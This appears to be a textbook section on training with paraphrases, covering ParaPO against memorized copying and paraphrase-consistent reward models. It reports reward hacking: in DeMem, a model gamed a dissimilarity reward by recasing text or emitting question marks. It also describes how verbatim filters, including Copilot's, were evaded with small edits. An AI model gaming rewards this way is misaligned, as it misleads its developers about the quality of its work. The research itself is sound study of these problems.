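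## Using paraphrases as preference data

A model may still recite a memorized text after a tester has detected the memorization. Preference training on paraphrases is one way to discourage this. Developers can also use paraphrases to correct reward models, which score answers during training and sometimes score the same answer differently when it is reworded.

### Copying that nobody asked for

A user who asks a model for an original speech may get sentences that someone else published. Besides copyright, Chen and colleagues raise concerns about plagiarism, privacy and the loss of originality. They propose Paraphrase Preference Optimization (ParaPO) as a remedy.

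An older approach, called unlearning, makes chosen texts less probable. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2023) does this by gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step on those texts, and reports little harm to the general abilities of larger models. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) changes the model's probabilities at selected tokens so that it can't reproduce a passage exactly but still retains the meaning. Both methods need a list of texts to protect, and a developer can't list everything that a model might recite. ParaPO is meant to weaken the model's general tendency to copy.

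Chen and colleagues build the training data separately for each model, because models memorize different passages:

1. They take a million documents from a filtered collection of web pages.
2. They give the model the first 64 tokens of each document and compare its next 32 tokens with the real ones.
3. They keep the 16,000 passages that the model reproduced most closely.
4. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrases each passage at about the same length, and the two versions form a preference pair with the paraphrase as the better text.

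### The training loss

ParaPO uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Large Language Models* (2026) describes as preference training without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For an original passage x and its paraphrase y, the loss is

ℓ(x, y) = −log σ( β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β log[π(x) / π₀(x)] )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole paraphrase, and π₀(y) is the probability assigned by the reference model, a fixed copy from before this training. The logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) therefore measures how far training has raised or lowered the paraphrase's log probability, and the other logarithm does the same for the original.

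The margin is the difference between these two changes, multiplied by β. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the reference to reach the same margin. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as that number approaches 1.

Suppose β is 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, and training has raised the paraphrase's log probability by 2, making it about seven times as probable, and lowered the original's by 3, making it about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. Before training, both changes were zero, so the loss was log 2, or 0.693.

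The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two texts' log probabilities. If the paraphrase's log probability had fallen by 1 and the original's by 6, the loss would also be 0.474, although both texts would have become less probable. The model can therefore reduce the loss by making the original less probable, without learning to write the paraphrase. It can do this by changing its predictions for only a few tokens. Lowering the probability of a single token from 98% to 5% reduces the log probability of the whole passage by about 3.

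According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), preference training of this kind mostly changes how likely a model is to do things it can already do, and may miss errors that arise only when the model continues its own text. The ParaPO pairs contain web pages and another model's rewrites, but none of the trained model's own stories or speeches, so any reduction in copying in those has to carry over from the web passages.

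### How much copying remained

For the web and book tests, Chen and colleagues gave the model the start of a passage and counted its continuation as a copy if it scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. For creative writing, they asked the model for stories, poems and speeches and measured the share of 11-grams (runs of 11 consecutive words or word pieces) that also appear in the Pile, a large public training set. In the quotation test, they asked for the opening of a named public-domain book or poem.

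The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns should be high and the others low.

| Training | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | 11-grams copied in creative writing | Knowledge (MMLU) | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 64.0 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning the books by gradient ascent | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 63.9 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 63.9 | 20.0 |
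| ParaPO on random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 63.7 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO on memorized passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 61.2 | 1.5 |

Unlearning almost eliminated copying from the books, as expected, because the researchers unlearned the same data set they used in the book test. It hardly affected copying in creative writing. ParaPO reduced copying in all three tests, even though it had not trained on any of the test passages. Fine-tuning on the paraphrases alone did little, so the training evidently needed to include the original as the worse choice.

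ParaPO also lowered Llama's math score by 4.5 points and its reasoning score by 3.5. On Qwen 2.5 7B, both scores rose slightly, and copying in creative writing fell from 15.1% to 10.2%.

The largest loss was in quotation. Llama gave the requested opening in 26.5% of cases before ParaPO and 1.5% afterwards. The training taught the model to avoid memorized text, and the pairs didn't distinguish users who want a famous passage from users who want something new.

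### Keeping famous quotations available

To restore this distinction, Chen and colleagues added a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before the user's request. Half of the training pairs, chosen at random, had the system prompt "Copying: No" and the paraphrase as the preferred text. The other half had "Copying: Yes" and the original as the preferred text. From these pairs, the model should learn when to quote.

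They tested this on Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had trained to follow instructions. That training used no paraphrase pairs, but it had already reduced copying from 17.3% to 8.7% in creative writing and from 16.0% to 1.2% on books. ParaPO therefore had less copying to remove than in the base model.

In the table, "mixed" means that half of the training data was ordinary preference data, which Chen and colleagues added to protect the model's other abilities. AlpacaEval 2 measures how well a model answers ordinary requests.

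| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web passages copied | 11-grams copied in creative writing | Quotations recalled | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 32.8 |
| Original, told in plain words to be original | 16.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 | 32.8 |
| ParaPO without system prompts | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 32.6 |
| ParaPO, "Copying: No" | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Mixed ParaPO, "Copying: No" | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
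| Mixed ParaPO, "Copying: Yes" | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.8 |

Without training, an instruction barely changed creative writing but removed more than a third of the quotations that users had asked for. After the mixed training, the model kept nearly all of its quotations under "Copying: Yes" and copied about a quarter less in creative writing under "Copying: No".

However, it answered ordinary requests less well under "Copying: No", scoring 23.9 instead of 32.8. A developer who wants both good answers and little copying might prefer a simpler variant with no system prompts and 10% ordinary preference data. This variant scored 34.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and copied 7.1% of 11-grams in creative writing, but it recalled only 16.5% of the quotations.

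The system prompt also has to match the request. If an application always uses "Copying: No", a user who asks for the Gettysburg Address may get a reworded version. If it always uses "Copying: Yes", creative writing is no more original than before.

### Rewarding difference

Earlier work tried to discourage copying without showing the model what to write instead. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (Kassem, 2023) describes an early version of the DeMem method, which used reinforcement learning. The model received the first part of a passage from the Pile and wrote the next 50 tokens. The less its text resembled the real continuation, the higher its reward.

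At first, the model earned its reward by writing the same continuation in capitals or lowercase. Later it changed single words and numbers, and eventually it replaced whole phrases. When training went on too long, it produced question marks or repeated the same word. All of these make a text different, so a reward for difference alone does not favor good writing.

The method still reduced the number of near copies from 1,036 to 321 in a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The text also became harder to predict (perplexity rose from 1.92 to 4.46), which Kassem treats as a loss of fluency.

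Kassem describes the aim as paraphrasing but means something different. In one example, the training data gives Alice Green's address as "187 bob street", and the model should write "12 red street" instead. This protects Alice by making the statement false, whereas a faithful paraphrase would keep the address.

### Near copies and the information itself

A model can stop copying text exactly and still reproduce almost all of it. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter to demonstrate this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. The filter stored every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, and made the model choose a different token whenever it was about to complete one.

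The filter blocked every exact copy of a stored sequence, but the models often changed one token and then returned to the memorized text. They misspelled words, altered spaces or punctuation, or wrote "&" for "and". Across models of different sizes, the filtered text still scored about 0.6 against the real continuation on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

A filter in GitHub's commercial coding assistant, Copilot, had the same weakness. It could block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game Quake, but when Ippolito and colleagues gave it the beginning with French variable names, it completed the function with French names.

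They also measured how many copies an exact-match test misses when there is no filter. Counting continuations with a BLEU score above 0.75 identified up to twice as many memorized passages as counting exact matches. They caution that this threshold can also flag text that a human would not consider a copy.

These results cast doubt on only some of the evidence for ParaPO. In the web and book tests, a copy with every tenth word changed would still score about 0.9 on ROUGE-L and count as a copy, so the large drop on books is unlikely to come from small edits. The creative writing test is weaker, because changing one word in every 11 would reduce the measured copying to zero.

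Chen and colleagues suspect that their models do something a little like this, copying a stretch of memorized text and only then departing from it. In Tulu's stories, ParaPO cut the share of copied 11-grams from 7.5% to 3.8%, while the share of copied 5-grams fell only from 97.4% to 97.0%. This is weak evidence, since nearly every run of five words appears somewhere in a collection as large as the Pile, whether or not the model memorized it.

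ParaPO is therefore most useful against long, accidental, word-for-word copying, which matters for copyright, plagiarism and originality. It does much less to reduce the copying of ideas. When Chen and colleagues compared Tulu's stories with existing books, the share with more than four events in common fell from 2.0% to 1.2% after ParaPO, but the share with more than two characters in common rose from 5.9% to 6.4%.

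ParaPO also does not protect private information. If a memorized web page contains someone's phone number, a faithful paraphrase also contains it, and ParaPO marks that paraphrase as the better text. Training might even help the model memorize the number. *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion* (Pappu, Porter et al., 2025) found that a method closely related to DPO made models more likely to reproduce their preference data than training with a reward model did. A developer would have to remove personal details from the pairs before training.

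The memorized text remains in the model, as the return of quotations under "Copying: Yes" shows, so someone who wants to extract it may still succeed. Chen and colleagues also tested only models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and larger models tend to memorize more.

### Reward models that score paraphrases alike

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Developers train it on human judgments, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the score depends on wording that has nothing to do with quality, the language model can learn to produce that wording and get high scores for worse answers.

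In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models for this weakness. They started from RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers then altered the prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better.

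For one of these changes, Llama 3 70B paraphrased both the prompt and the answers. Accuracy fell from 91% to 75% for a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters and from 88% to 80% for InternLM2 20B. Larger models were not always more stable, since a Skywork model with 70 billion parameters fell from 92% to 82%.

Paraphrasing errors may explain some of this loss. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the altered texts by hand, and a poor rewrite can make the better answer worse. As with the reworded benchmark questions, any change can also lower an accurate model's score more than it can raise it.

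Changes that involve no paraphraser give clearer evidence. Replacing ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets cut InternLM2's accuracy from 88% to 53%. In the math problems, the better solution always had its final answer in a box, while the worse one always gave it after a heading. When the researchers swapped these formats, the smaller Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, apparently because the model had learned to favor boxed answers.

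To make the scores more stable, Wu and colleagues paraphrased the answers in the training data and added a penalty. Let s be the human score for an answer y to a prompt x, let R be the reward model's score, and let y′ be the paraphrase. The model minimizes the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

The first term is the usual squared error against the human score. The second grows as the model's scores for the original and the paraphrase move apart, and α, usually 10, sets its weight. Suppose people gave an answer 4 points, and the model gives the original 3.5 and the paraphrase 3.0. The loss is 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75. If the model gave both versions 3.4, the loss would be 0.36, even though 3.4 is further than 3.5 from the human score. The penalty trades some accuracy on the original for consistency.

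The table compares a reward model trained in the usual way to one trained with the penalty. "Altered" covers all the changes that apply to each kind of question, and the last two columns give the loss from paraphrasing alone.

| Questions | Original, usual training | Original, penalty | Altered, usual training | Altered, penalty | Points lost to paraphrasing, usual training | Points lost to paraphrasing, penalty |
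|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% | 4.9 | 5.5 |

The penalty helped with paraphrases of ordinary chat and safety questions, but it helped little with difficult chat and slightly increased the loss on reasoning. It also reduced the average loss from other changes, such as typing errors and irrelevant text, for all four kinds of question, even though the model had trained only on paraphrases.

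Accuracy on the original questions fell in every category. On safety questions, the model with the penalty was less accurate both before and after the changes, so its smaller drop doesn't help a developer who needs correct safety judgments. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because their training data contained no safety examples.

Treating each paraphrase as an extra training example with the same human score also helped, but less than the penalty did. On ordinary chat, accuracy after the changes was 80.8% with this method and 82.6% with the penalty. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used reWordBench to compare other ways of training robust reward models.

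Wu and colleagues also tested whether the more consistent reward model leads to better answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The researchers also fine-tuned language models on each reward model's selections. A judge model chose the results from the reward model with the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons.

The judge was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases, so it may have favored answers that suited its style. To rule out a preference for longer answers, the researchers repeated the comparison with pairs of nearly equal length. The win rates were 58% and 57% when the reward model picked from 64 answers, and 52% for the fine-tuned model. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% could easily be due to chance.

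### Learning the paraphraser's style

In every ParaPO pair, the preferred text is a machine-written paraphrase and the rejected text comes from the web. The model can learn from any consistent difference between the two, including differences unrelated to memorization. A program that only counts words can often tell them apart, so a language model probably can too.

The differences can be obvious, as in one printed training example. The original, a hospital's job advertisement, describes people who come to work "with the simple aim of changing the world". The rewrite calls them "a vibrant community of professionals" whose shared goal is "making a profound impact". The original also stops mid-sentence because the researchers had cut it at 96 tokens, and the paraphraser supplied an ending. The model could learn from such a pair to prefer promotional language or finished sentences.

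Training on random passages gives some idea of how much the difference in style matters. Most of these passages were probably not memorized, but their paraphrases differed from them in style in the same way. On Llama, this training achieved about three quarters of ParaPO's reduction in copying on web text, half in creative writing, and a fifth on books. A general preference for the paraphraser's style could explain part of this effect, but it may not explain all of it, because the model has memorized some random web passages too.

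Another measurement suggests that memorization did matter. Chen and colleagues took 10,000 web documents that were not in the training pairs and compared the probabilities Llama assigned to them before and after ParaPO. Most probabilities hardly changed. The largest drops were among texts that had been very easy for the model to predict, which it was more likely to have memorized. If the model had learned only to avoid human writing, the other texts should also have become much less probable.

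This doesn't settle how the model's own writing changed. After training without ordinary preference data, Tulu's scores under "Copying: No" fell from 32.8 to 5.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 78.2 to 53.2 on following precise instructions. Avoiding quotations can hardly explain such large losses on ordinary requests, so the model must have learned something else from the pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on paraphrases alone can reduce the quality of long answers, but they did not test whether the answers had come to resemble the paraphraser's writing. A paraphraser could also pass on a preference that no reader would notice in the text, as in the experiments on subliminal learning.

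To separate style from memorization, researchers could add pairs made from passages the model has not memorized and mark the human original as better in half of them. The paraphraser's style would then be a less reliable sign of the preferred text. Using several paraphrasers would also make it harder for the model to learn any one paraphraser's style.

The penalty for reward models carries less of this risk because it does not mark either version as better. But if the paraphraser makes an answer less clear or less polite, the penalty still pushes the two scores together, and the reward model learns to ignore a difference that users would care about.
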